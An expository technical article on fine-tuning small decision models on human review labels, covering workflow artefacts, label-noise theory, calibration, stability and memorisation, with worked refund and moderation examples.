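# Fine-tuning small decision models on human review labels: workflow artefacts, label noise and generalisation

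## What a small decision model learns from when it is trained on review labels

A decision model reads a case, a question about the case and a fixed set of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Typical jobs are routing support tickets, moderating posts and approving or rejecting claims. An organisation that wants such a model often already has training data in the decisions its reviewers have recorded. Engineers fine-tune a small model trained elsewhere, which means they train it further on those decisions. Each decision serves as a review label, the answer treated as correct for that case.

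A reviewer's decision depends partly on the case, partly on the office's own rules and partly on chance features of the review queue, but the database stores only a single label. A model that agrees with past reviewers may therefore have learned to judge cases or only to follow one office's habits. Some labels will also be plainly wrong, and it isn't obvious how much harm they do.

### From a refund request to a training row

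Suppose a buyer reports that a 60-yuan teapot arrived cracked, attaches a photograph and asks for a refund without returning the pot. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, interviewed 29 merchants and platform workers who handle such claims. The interviewees worked on several platforms, so the process described below is a composite, and any one company may not follow all of it.

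Software processes the claim first. One platform worker said that refund-only claims of up to 20 yuan are basically approved without review and counted as an internal loss. A merchant said the same of the first few claims from any normal account. Suppose the teapot's buyer has claimed often before. The teapot also costs more than 20 yuan, so neither shortcut applies. The software proposes a settlement, the buyer rejects it, and the case goes to a human reviewer, who compares the photograph with the chat log and the order. If nothing looks wrong, the claim is approved by default. Ruling the evidence invalid takes more effort, because another worker said a supervisor has to agree first. The reviewer approves the claim, and the database records the decision as "approve".

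Some months later an engineer exports the database. The row for the teapot contains the case text, a question ("Should the platform refund this buyer?"), three options (approve, reject, ask for more evidence) and the label "approve". It probably doesn't include the reviewer's reasons or the fact that a rejection would have needed a second signature.

The *criterion* is the property the organisation wants the model to judge, here whether the goods fell short of what the seller promised. For example, a cracked teapot meets the criterion if the seller described it as whole.

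A *convention* is a rule, written or unwritten, that reviewers consistently follow to decide how a criterion applies. *CyberJurors* (2026), which simulates second-hand sales disputes with language models as jurors, states in its prompt that the buyer needs conclusive evidence of a serious mismatch and that a buyer who did not read the listing carefully should normally lose. Neither convention follows from the idea of faulty goods, and another marketplace could choose differently. A merchant told Zhang and colleagues that one platform asks for videos or pictures, order numbers or the outer box, while another refunds a buyer who simply reports the item broken, so the same damaged item can correctly receive different labels on the two platforms.

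A *workflow artefact* is a pattern in the labels that comes from how the organisation routed, displayed or processed cases and is unrelated to the criterion. If approving takes one click but rejecting requires a supervisor, approvals would probably be more common in the hours when no supervisor is available. Worse, the export may mix claims that a person examined with claims that the software approved automatically. Thousands of rows are then labelled "approve" although nobody looked at the photograph, and a model can very easily learn the pattern "cheap item, clean account, approve" from them.

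Whether the 20-yuan rule is a convention or an artefact depends on the question in the row. If the question is whether the platform should pay, the rule is a deliberate policy and the model should learn it. If the question is whether the goods were faulty, price gives the model no information about the crack, and the rule introduces errors into the labels. The engineer who writes the question months later decides which case applies, possibly without noticing. Researchers use the term "proxy label" for a recorded outcome that stands in for the property of interest, and *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) sets out a causal framework for such labels.

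An organisation may want a model to learn its labelling conventions. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the classifiers from 24 language-processing papers with an untrained general decision model. It could replace the original on 12 of 46 test sets. They most often attributed its shortfalls to an annotation convention that the label's name does not state. Even a very capable model cannot infer a house rule that appears nowhere in its input, and past labels are one of the few sources of evidence for such rules. Past labels also reflect workflow artefacts, which are of no use once the queue changes.

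Some labels depend on facts that are not in the case file. In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Du, Li and Huang (2026) studied seller appeals on a large e-commerce platform, where a second reviewer re-examines the first reviewer's rejections. The second reviewer often overturned a rejection after an extra check, such as a query to a supplier database, and overturned cases involved 144% more verification steps on average than the rest. A model trained only on the case files can therefore receive near-identical appeals with opposite labels. Du and colleagues also found that several overlapping written procedures were in force at once, and that first reviewers interpreted them differently. When only some reviewers follow a rule, its effect on the training labels is closer to noise than to a convention the model can learn.

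*Label noise* means recorded labels that differ from the ones the criterion calls for, and how the errors are distributed matters as well as how many there are. Symmetric noise spreads the wrong labels evenly over the other options, while confusable-pair noise puts them all on one similar option. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) found that confusable-pair noise reduced one small model's accuracy by more than twice as much as the same share of symmetric noise. Case-dependent noise varies in probability with features of the case, so a model can learn to predict the error itself. Most workflow artefacts are of this kind, since price and account history are included in the row.

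### Case in, probabilities out

Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) includes a recorded request to Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe, about a support ticket from a customer whose payout had bounced for the third time in a week. Asked which team should handle the ticket, Jev returned "billing" with probability 0.97. It gave a probability of 0.89 that the customer needed a reply the same day and 0.07 that the customer was asking for a refund. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, a question can have as its answer a choice from a list, a score on a rubric or the probability that a statement is true, and the model evaluates each question independently.

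Brom and Li (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, give the general form. The model computes a score $z_j$ for each option $j$, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/T)}{\sum_l \exp(z_l/T)}$$

A higher temperature $T$ makes the probabilities more even. One shared function scores every option, so the caller can change the number and wording of the options between requests, which an ordinary classifier with one output per class does not allow.

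Two common designs produce their scores differently. Laya, an open model, is an encoder, a network that reads the whole input at once and produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) describes the input as the question, then each option preceded by a marker token, then the case. This sequence passes through 28 layers, two more layers mix the results, and a small network turns the vector at each marker into that option's score.

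The other design starts from an ordinary language model. The prompt lists the options under letters and ends where the answer would begin. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software keeps only those for A, B and C and rescales them to sum to 1. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) uses bracketed numbers instead of letters, which removes the limit of 26 options.

The method used to read the answer out of the model seems to have little effect on accuracy. In *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, Rastogi and Saravia (2026) trained five readouts on the same 0.6-billion-parameter language model with the same 15 public English datasets. All five were between 81.3% and 82.0% accurate on new cases from those datasets. Moving to a 4-billion-parameter model added 4 points on such cases and 11 points on datasets absent from training. The comparison included only language models,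 so it doesn't show how an encoder like Laya would have done.

In a TypeSafe example that AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes, Jev estimates only whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code checks eligibility and applies the refund limit. Dividing the work this way puts the 20-yuan rule in the code, where someone can read and change it, and allows the training labels to cover a narrower question.

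### Jev and its ancestors

TypeSafe released Jev on 15 September 2026. The founder's launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), advertised intelligence similar to that of existing language models on suitable tasks, at a hundredth of the time and cost. The company has not published the architecture or the training data. Open implementations followed within days, according to *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026), and by November one public leaderboard listed about 150. Cloudflare, Microsoft and OpenAI have their own decision models.

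Research papers arrived almost as quickly. In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) read all 28 they could find from 19 to 24 September and traced the parts of the interface to earlier work. Researchers had long turned classification into filling a blank with one of a few chosen words, and *UltraBERT-JEV* (2026) places encoder models like Laya in that line of work. Search engines already used models that score a document by the probability of "true" against "false". The idea of handing uncertain cases to someone else goes back at least to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on the reject option. Jev mostly packaged these ideas in an interface with options that the caller declares for each request, guaranteed valid output, and a probability meant for software to act on.

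The audit found little evidence that the new interface improves accuracy. Of the 27 papers that evaluated a model, 21 had no baseline that read answer probabilities from an ordinary language model, so their results can't show whether the interface helped. The five that examined such probabilities found no clear advantage, and in one matched comparison both approaches scored 0.761. Claims that Jev equalled larger models often came from tests that nearly every strong model passes. In social-science annotation, it trailed the best language model by a median of 11.6 points of macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight. Twelve papers reported neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results. At least seven used synthetic data in their evaluations, and in one of them the same AI agent wrote both the texts and the correct answers. Tang and Zheng warn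 that the audit covers only nine days and essentially one version of one hosted model. Its findings are much more relevant to the interface than to what happens when a company fine-tunes a small model on its own decisions.

### What one row does to the model

Fine-tuning on labels usually minimises cross-entropy. For a single row, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label. In the teapot example, suppose the model leans towards asking for more evidence before it is trained.

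| Option | Score | Probability | Target | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more evidence | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Approve (recorded label) | 1.0 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Reject | 0.0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

The loss is −ln 0.24, or about 1.41. Its slope with respect to each score is the probability minus the target, so training raises the score for "approve" in proportion to 0.76 and lowers the score for "ask for more evidence" in proportion to 0.67. If the scores themselves move by exactly those amounts, as in the last column, the loss falls to 0.60. Real training adjusts the weights that produce the scores, in much smaller steps and over many rows.

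This calculation doesn't include the crack. If the model can't tell a hundred rows apart and 70 of them are labelled "approve", the loss is smallest when the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.70, whether those approvals resulted from broken teapots or absent supervisors. A different loss function doesn't obviously help. Laya's trainer adds a reward built from strictly proper scoring rules, which on average also give the best score when the probabilities match the label frequencies.

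Many teams adjust only a small part of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. Training changes only the thin matrices. For a 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix, which has about a million numbers, two thin matrices of width 8 have 16,384 numbers in total.

Li and Wagle compared models before and after fine-tuning, using public datasets with human annotations. On a set of banking questions with 77 possible intents, their 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 22.2% before fine-tuning, 60.5% after full fine-tuning and 59.0% after LoRA. The 4-billion-parameter model started at 69.0% and gained about 6 points with either method. On JevBench, a public test of 231 mixed cases, the larger model scored 81.4% before fine-tuning, 80.1% after full fine-tuning and 84.0% after LoRA. The highest and lowest of these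 scores differ by only nine cases. The big gain came when the small model had to learn a particular set of categories, which is roughly what one would expect if models learn conventions well from labels.

### Agreement, calibration and stability

The obvious way to grade the result is to count how often the model matches the reviewers on cases it has not seen. Raw agreement flatters a model when one answer dominates. If reviewers approve 90% of claims, a model that approves everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

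$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that the model and the reviewers would reach by chance, given their approval rates. The model that approves everything has a kappa of 0. A model that approves 90% of claims, as the reviewers do, and agrees with them on 94% has a chance agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and a kappa of 0.67.

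Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The usual method sorts cases into bins by the model's confidence in its top answer, then averages the gaps between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. If 200 cases at 0.9 confidence turn out 80% right, and 100 cases at 0.6 turn out 60% right, the error is two thirds of 0.10, or about 0.07. Brom and Li point out that the figure depends on the choice of bins and is too high when bins hold few cases. With review labels, "right" means "matches the record", so even if a model is perfectly calibrated to the office's decisions, its 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance that the teapot was broken.

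An organisation may want a model that agrees with past reviewers, applies the criterion correctly, or makes stable decisions, and a model can do one of these without the others. A stable model gives the same case the same decision when something irrelevant to the criterion changes. Retraining is one such change, because each training run starts from a random seed and different seeds produce different models from the same data. Khan and Misri fine-tuned Laya with four seeds on 2,818 rows that a language model had written and labelled. Accuracy on 1,065 new cases was always 86.8% or 86.9%, yet about 9.5% of individual decisions differed between seeds, because the models made similar numbers of mistakes on different cases. At that rate, about one in ten buyers asking for a refund would get an answer that depended on the seed, though most of the cases tested were support tickets, and a plain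 yes-or-no question might give a lower figure.

A hosted model's outputs can change even when the customer hasn't retrained it. Tang and Zheng cite a study in which 4 of 510 Jev labels changed when the same run was repeated. Nearly all the results they reviewed came from version 1.13, and TypeSafe has since released 1.14. Settings can have a larger effect. In another study in their audit, swapping the names "yes" and "no" while leaving the definitions in place lowered Jev's AUC from 0.815 to 0.581. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a true case above a false one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Only one of the 27 papers ran such a test. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* reports the same weakness in an ordinary language model and removes it from a decision model by changing only how the options appear in the input. Stability alone is weak evidence that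 a model is good, because a model that approves every case is also perfectly stable.

The standard check is an in-distribution test, which uses new cases from the same source and process as the training cases. It can give the worse model a higher score. Suppose 1,000 held-out claims include 60 unfounded ones that were approved under the 20-yuan rule, and the other 940 labels are correct. A model that judges the goods perfectly would differ from the recorded labels on those 60 claims and score 94%, while a model that has learned the price rule would score 100%. Distinguishing the two requires labels that did not pass through that queue, or a transfer test on cases from another source, period, reviewer group, question or format.

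## What learning theory predicts about wrong and biased labels

If reviewers approved 70 of a hundred refund claims that look alike to the model, cross-entropy training pushes its approval probability towards 0.70. The same holds for any set of options. Take a group of cases that the model can't tell apart, and let $q_j$ be the share of them that reviewers labelled $j$. If the model gives option $j$ the probability $p_j$, its average loss on the group is

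$$L = -\sum_j q_j \ln p_j = -\sum_j q_j \ln q_j + \sum_j q_j \ln \frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

The first sum on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second is never negative and is zero only when every $p_j$ equals $q_j$. With plenty of data, the model therefore becomes a good estimate of what the office would have recorded, whether or not that record is correct.

Whether that estimate leads to the right decisions depends on the pattern of the errors. Some patterns barely affect decisions even when most labels are wrong, while others change decisions when only one label in ten is wrong.

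### Yes-or-no questions

Take a moderation question, "Does this post break the rules?", and let $\eta$ be the probability that a post does, given everything in its row. For many posts $\eta$ is close to 0 or 1. It lies somewhere in between when the row leaves out a fact that matters, such as an earlier exchange between two users. Reviewers miss a violation with probability $\rho_+$ and raise a false alarm with probability $\rho_-$. A "yes" can enter the record in either of two ways, so its probability is

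$$\tilde\eta = (1-\rho_+)\,\eta + \rho_-\,(1-\eta)$$

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves this formula for error rates that may differ from case to case. Two simple versions of it give very different results.

With 20% symmetric noise, both error rates are 0.2 and the recorded probability is 0.8η + 0.2(1 − η), or 0.2 + 0.6η. This equals 0.5 when η is 0.5 and rises with η, so the noise never changes which label is more probable. A model that matches the recorded probabilities perfectly and chooses the more probable option therefore makes the same decisions as it would have made after training on correct labels.

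Suppose that reviewers miss 40% of violations and never raise a false alarm. The recorded probability of a violation is then 0.6η, which exceeds one half only when η is above 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The model therefore lets through posts that have a 70% or 80% chance of breaking the rules.

| True probability η | Recorded, 20% symmetric noise | Recorded, 40% of violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
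| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

In 2013 Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, gave the general rule for errors that depend only on the correct answer. A model that has learned the noisy labels perfectly says "yes" when η is above

$$\frac{\tfrac12-\rho_-}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}$$

One-sided errors are probably common in review work. In the refund office, a rejection needs a supervisor's agreement, so wrong approvals are likely to outnumber wrong rejections.

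One-sided errors of this kind don't change the order of the cases, because 0.6η still rises with η. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) makes the same point about sorting particle signals in astronomy, where noisy labels are enough to learn the scores and only the cut-off is hard to find. An office that knew its reviewers missed 40% of violations could lower the cut-off to 0.30 and recover the right decisions.

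Symmetric noise can lead to wrong decisions when an organisation uses a cut-off other than 0.50. Suppose the software removes a post automatically only when the model gives a probability of at least 0.90. A model trained perfectly on labels with 20% symmetric noise never gives a probability above 0.80, so the software removes nothing. The cut-off that corresponds to a true probability of 0.90 is 0.74. Menon and colleagues show that only the 0.50 cut-off stays correct under such noise, and that correcting any other cut-off requires knowing the noise rate.

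### More than two options

With $K$ options, start with clear-cut cases, where one option is certainly right. Symmetric noise at rate $\rho$ leaves the right option with a share of $1-\rho$ and gives each of the others $\rho/(K-1)$. The right option keeps the largest share as long as

$$1-\rho > \frac{\rho}{K-1}, \quad\text{that is}\quad \rho < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

For a desk that routes tickets to ten teams, the limit for evenly spread errors is 90%. Even if 85% of the labels were wrong, the right team would have 15% of them and each wrong team about 9.4%. Confusable-pair noise puts all the errors on one wrong team, so the condition becomes $1-\rho>\rho$ and the limit is 50%, however many teams there are. If 51% of the tickets meant for billing are labelled "refunds", a perfectly fitted model sends all the billing tickets to refunds.

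Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, cover both patterns with one theorem. On clear-cut cases, label errors leave the best decision unchanged if and only if reviewers record the correct option more often than any other single option, in every case and whichever option is correct. They tested the symmetric limit by deliberately corrupting the labels on images of the ten handwritten digits. A small network's accuracy held up until about 90% of the labels were wrong and then collapsed.

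### Why the damage starts before the limits

Real queues contain ambiguous cases, where far fewer label errors are enough to change the best guess. Suppose the correct team for a certain kind of ticket is billing with probability 0.45, refunds with 0.40 and technical support with 0.15. Reviewers send a tenth of the true billing tickets to refunds and make no other mistakes. Billing's share of the labels falls to 0.405 and refunds' share rises to 0.445, so the best guess changes from billing to refunds. Any error rate above 5.6% would cause this change, compared with 50% for clear-cut cases.

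Symmetric noise can't reverse the order in this way, because it moves every option towards an equal share by the same factor. Zhu and colleagues prove that no other kind of noise has this guarantee if nothing is known in advance about how ambiguous the cases are. But symmetric noise still narrows the gaps between options. At 20% symmetric noise, billing's lead of 5 points shrinks to 3.5, which a small sample can easily miss.

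The effect of limited data is easiest to see with two models competing for the same job. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a result that goes back to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird's 1988 work. If a yes-or-no model has a true error rate of $R$ and the labels have symmetric noise at rate $\rho$, the model disagrees with the labels at the rate

$$\rho + (1-2\rho)R$$

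Label noise narrows the measured gap between a better model and a worse one, although the better model still looks better on average. If one model errs on 5% of cases and another on 10%, they disagree with the labels on 23% and 26% of cases at 20% noise. At 40% noise they disagree on 41% and 42%, so the gap has shrunk from 50 cases in a thousand to 10.

Angluin and Laird also derived how many training rows are enough to choose a good rule from a finite list when one rule on the list is perfect. The number grows with $1/(1-2\rho)^2$, so it is 2.8 times its clean-label value at 20% noise, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. A neural network isn't a finite list of rules and no rule may be perfect, so these multipliers indicate the trend but not how many rows an actual project needs.

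Noise also makes each training step less reliable. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied evaluators that grade the steps of a worked solution. Software produced their training labels by marking a step correct if at least one of 16 model-written continuations reached the right answer. In a simplified linear model with symmetric noise, they calculated the average squared size of the update from one row, at the point where the model already has the right probabilities. It is proportional to

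$$(1-4\rho)\,\eta(1-\eta)+\rho$$

For a fairly clear case with η = 0.95, this rises more than fourfold, from 0.048 with clean labels to 0.21 with 20% noise. For a case with η = 0.5, it stays at 0.25. With clean labels, training would settle on the clear cases, but with noisy labels those cases keep moving the weights almost as much as the ambiguous ones do.

These effects help explain why fine-tuned models can fail well within the theoretical limits. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), flipping 40% of the labels cut a half-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a yes-or-no sentiment task from 94.4% to 57.7%, although a 7-billion-parameter model still scored 85.1%.

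### A queue flag that is usually right

Menon and colleagues prove that error rates can vary from case to case without changing the best yes-or-no decision, as long as reviewers are equally likely to err in either direction and the error rate stays below one half for every case. Reviewers could, for example, mislabel 35% of long posts and 5% of short ones. Workflow artefacts can break these conditions because they concentrate errors in particular places and push them in one direction.

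In a hypothetical moderation system, software flags every post as either "likely violation" or "likely fine", and the flag is right for 95% of posts. Reviewers see the flag beside the post and copy it on 40% of posts. On the rest, they judge for themselves and are right 90% of the time, whatever the flag shows. The example also assumes that a post's content determines whether it breaks the rules.

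When the flag is right, the label is right with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 94%. When the flag is wrong, the label is right only if the reviewer ignored the flag and judged correctly, which has probability 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. We can compare a model that follows a content rule and judges every post correctly with one that follows a queue rule and repeats the flag.

| Agreement with the recorded label | Flag right (95% of posts) | Flag wrong (5% of posts) | All posts |
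|---|---|---|---|
| Content rule | 94% | 54% | 92.0% |
| Queue rule | 94% | 46% | 91.6% |

Overall, the content rule would match the label at a rate of 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.54 = 0.920, and the queue rule at 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.46 = 0.916, so an in-distribution test would hardly separate the two models. In a test on 1,000 posts they would disagree on about 50, and on average the content rule would match the label on 27 of those and the queue rule on 23. By chance, the queue rule would score higher in roughly a quarter of such tests. A test would need about 8,400 posts for the content rule to score higher 95% of the time.

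If the flagging software breaks and starts assigning flags by coin toss, the content rule still scores 100% against the true labels, but the queue rule falls to 50%.

More copying turns this near-tie into a win for the queue rule. Let reviewers copy the flag on a share $c$ of posts. When the flag is wrong, the label nevertheless matches it with probability

$$c + 0.1(1-c) = 0.1+0.9c$$

This passes one half when $c$ passes 4/9, or about 44%. Beyond that point, the best possible predictor of the labels follows the queue wherever the flag and the content conflict. With 50% copying, the queue rule matches 93.0% of labels and the content rule 92.5%. Label accuracy is up from 92.0% at 40% copying because the flag is right more often than the reviewers are, so an office that monitored only label accuracy would see an improvement.

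The 44% figure also assumes a model that reads content perfectly. Suppose instead that the model judges 97% of posts correctly and that its mistakes are independent of the flag's. At 40% copying, a model that ignored the flag would match 89.5% of the labels, fewer than the queue rule matches. It would have to judge more than 99.5% of posts correctly to do better than that rule. A model that can use both the flag and its own reading will predict the labels best by following the flag whenever the two conflict, because the label matches the flag in 64% of those conflicts, even though the model's reading is correct in 63% of them. For this model, the queue rule predicts the labels better than reading the content does at any copying rate above about 17%.

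Moving the cut-off worked for one-sided errors, but it doesn't repair such a model. At 50% copying, reviewers record a violation for 55% of the harmless posts flagged "likely violation", but for only 45% of the real violations flagged "likely fine", so no single cut-off can separate violations from harmless posts. Among posts with the same flag, the labels still contain information about the truth. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) states the requirement as a miss rate and a false-alarm rate that sum to less than 1 for every case, rather than labels that are right on average. Here the sum is 0.60. Cut-offs of 0.75 for posts flagged as violations and 0.25 for the others would recover every correct decision, but only someone who knew that the flag was causing the errors would think to use them.

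If the export leaves out the flag, and nothing else in the row is related to it, the copied mistakes look like scattered noise at a rate of 8%, and the content rule is the best predictor again. This is probably rare, because flagging software usually uses features such as the wording of the post or the age of the account, and a model that receives the same features can partly reconstruct the flag.

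Zhu and colleagues have a measure, relative signal strength, that shows what more data could achieve here. For a yes-or-no question it is

$$\frac{\tilde\eta-\tfrac12}{\eta-\tfrac12}$$

or zero if that is negative. It compares how decisively the labels favour an answer with how decisively the truth does. At 40% copying it is 0.88 where the flag is right and 0.08 where the flag is wrong. At 50% copying it is zero for the posts with wrong flags. Zhu and colleagues bound the extra error from noisy labels by two terms. One is the share of cases whose signal strength is below some level $\kappa$, and the other shrinks as $1/(\kappa\sqrt{n})$ with $n$ training rows. By this bound, learning at a strength of 0.08 takes about 121 times as many rows as learning at 0.88. At zero strength, more rows from the same queue don't help at all.

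They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so in the worst case no training method that uses only the noisy labels can do much better than one that ignores the noise. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, reach a similar result, in which the unavoidable error is proportional to the average noise rate. Both are worst-case results, and a particular queue may be easier. Still, they suggest that a better loss function can't replace outside information about the label errors.

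### What single labels cannot reveal

That outside information is necessary because different violation rates and reviewer error rates can produce the same labels. Suppose reviewers marked 30% of the link-carrying posts from new accounts as violations. Perhaps 30% of those posts broke the rules and the reviewers made no mistakes, or perhaps 60% did and the reviewers missed half of them. The labels would look the same either way, even with a million rows. If the model can't distinguish between these posts, its best answer is "no violation" in the first case and "violation" in the second.

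Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, give an example where reviewers record three options with frequencies 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. One set of error rates implies that the true probabilities are about 0.18, 0.59 and 0.23. Another set fits the recorded frequencies equally well but implies 0.13, 0.70 and 0.17. The second option is the most probable in both cases, so the ambiguity in this example affects confidence but not the decision.

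The problem already exists when error rates depend only on the correct answer. If reviewers record violations for only 60% of the most blatant posts in the data, they may be missing 40% of violations, or the data may contain no posts that are certain to be violations. One solution is to assume that each option has some cases that certainly belong to it. Under that assumption, the miss rate in this example is 40%. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) relies on an assumption of this kind.

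Learning from labels with case-dependent noise requires much stronger assumptions. With $K$ options, error rates that depend only on the correct answer form a table of $K^2$ numbers. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) points out that when errors can also depend on the case, each of those numbers becomes an unknown function of the case. Prototypes among ordinary posts no longer help with link-carrying posts from new accounts, where reviewers may behave differently. According to *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021), published methods handle this by limiting the error rates, tying the errors to parts of the input or using extra information. Labels from the queue alone can't show whether any of these assumptions holds there.

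In the flag example, the record alone doesn't show that the flag is an artefact. The office might have a convention of removing flagged posts unless a reviewer finds a strong reason to keep them, and this could produce the same labels.

Nguyen and colleagues show that a problem with $C$ options becomes identifiable with at least $2C-1$ labels per case, or three for a yes-or-no question and five for three options. A theorem in *InstanT* (2023) requires only three labels per case for any number of options, but each label must carry enough information to distinguish all the options. Both results require the labels to be drawn independently. If the second and third reviewers can see the first one's decision, three labels may provide little more information than one.

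For the same reason, estimates of how many labels in a dataset are wrong deserve some suspicion. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an error-finding tool called Cleanlab on five datasets used to train reward models, which score a language model's answers. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in one human-labelled dataset, 47.8% in another, and 6.1% in a dataset labelled by a language model. Cleanlab looks for labels that are unlikely according to a trained model's predictions, so it could easily flag a legitimate difference of opinion or miss a bias that all the reviewers share.

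Reasonable evidence suggests that real errors depend on the case being labelled. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes a statistical test on Clothing1M, a large set of clothing photographs labelled from the text around each picture. The test rejected the hypothesis that errors were unrelated to the image. For language tasks, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 finding by Dawei Zhu and colleagues that BERT, an encoder from 2018, performed well with errors injected at random but substantially worse with realistic, case-dependent ones.

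### Memorised errors and learned patterns

So far the model has only learned frequencies, but a neural network can also memorise individual rows. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard networks could fit an entire training set whose labels were random. Such labels contain nothing general to learn, so the networks must have memorised them. According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), Devansh Arpit and colleagues then found that networks first learn simple patterns that many rows share, and fit the contradictory rows later. Sheng Liu and colleagues named the first phase early learning in 2020 and used it to limit memorisation.

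*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measures the two phases in small networks trained on deliberately corrupted labels. With 20% of the labels wrong, the network predicted the original, correct label for 96% of the corrupted rows after five passes through the data. Accuracy on new cases peaked between the third and sixth pass. Memorisation began around the tenth to twelfth pass, and after 200 passes the network reproduced 96–98% of the wrong labels. Its accuracy on new cases fell as memorisation increased.

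Fine-tuned language models seem to go through similar phases. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 study by Tänzer and colleagues in which BERT learned to recognise names in text with noisy labels, going through an initial fit, a settled period and then memorisation. It also cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which LoRA and similar methods were generally more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20–60%. Kim and colleagues attributed this to the small number of added weights, which leave less room to store individual errors.

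A model can memorise wrong labels and still generalise well. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on reasoning tasks such as addition, with some deliberately wrong answers. The models learned the general method first and memorised the wrong answers afterwards. By the end they reproduced nearly all the wrong answers but still solved new problems almost perfectly. Arithmetic has an exact rule that covers every case, though, so it's not clear that memorising wrong labels would do as little harm to a model that judges refund claims.

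The order of the phases can also vary. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks learning arithmetic fitted the wrong labels faster than the right ones when every update used the whole training set. A three-layer network trained on handwritten digits behaved similarly. The proposed explanation is that wrong labels can produce larger updates per row. Fine-tuning normally uses small batches, so the result may not carry over, but it is a good reason not to assume that networks always learn the right labels first.

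Even where early learning holds, it mainly protects against scattered mistakes. The rule "cheap item, clean account, approve" is simple and covers thousands of rows, and both make a pattern easy to learn early. Stopping training sooner would probably leave such an artefact in place, and might even favour it over subtler evidence in the text.

Many cleaning methods use a related idea, the small-loss hypothesis, that rows with a low loss early in training are likely to have correct labels. In the flag example with 50% copying, a model that has fitted the label frequencies assigns the correct label a probability of 0.45 on posts where the flag is wrong, for a loss of 0.80. It assigns the wrong label a probability of 0.55, for a loss of 0.60. A filter that discards high-loss rows would therefore remove the correct labels on those posts before the wrong ones.

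## Studies of reviewers: where errors and habits in the labels come from

Experiments on reviewers can show where labelling errors occur, which can't be determined from the labels in a queue alone. Researchers give the same cases to different people, or to the same people at another time or with other instructions, and compare the answers. Humans produced the labels in all the labelling studies below, but most were crowdworkers or students, and employed reviewers may behave differently.

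### Disagreement and error

Two moderators can disagree about a sarcastic comment without either making a mistake. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses "human label variation" for differences between labels that are each plausible, and reserves "error" for mistakes such as lapses of attention. She cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in which a fifth or more of the data showed variation of the plausible kind.

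Whether a split in the labels comes from real disagreement or from carelessness matters for training. If 60 of 100 competent moderators would remove a comment and 40 would keep it, a model that gives removal a probability of 0.60 has learned how contestable the comment is. But if the 40 were careless, the same probability makes a clear case look doubtful.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) is a dataset built to separate variation from error by having annotators check their own work. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same four judged everyone's labels and reasons without knowing whose they were.

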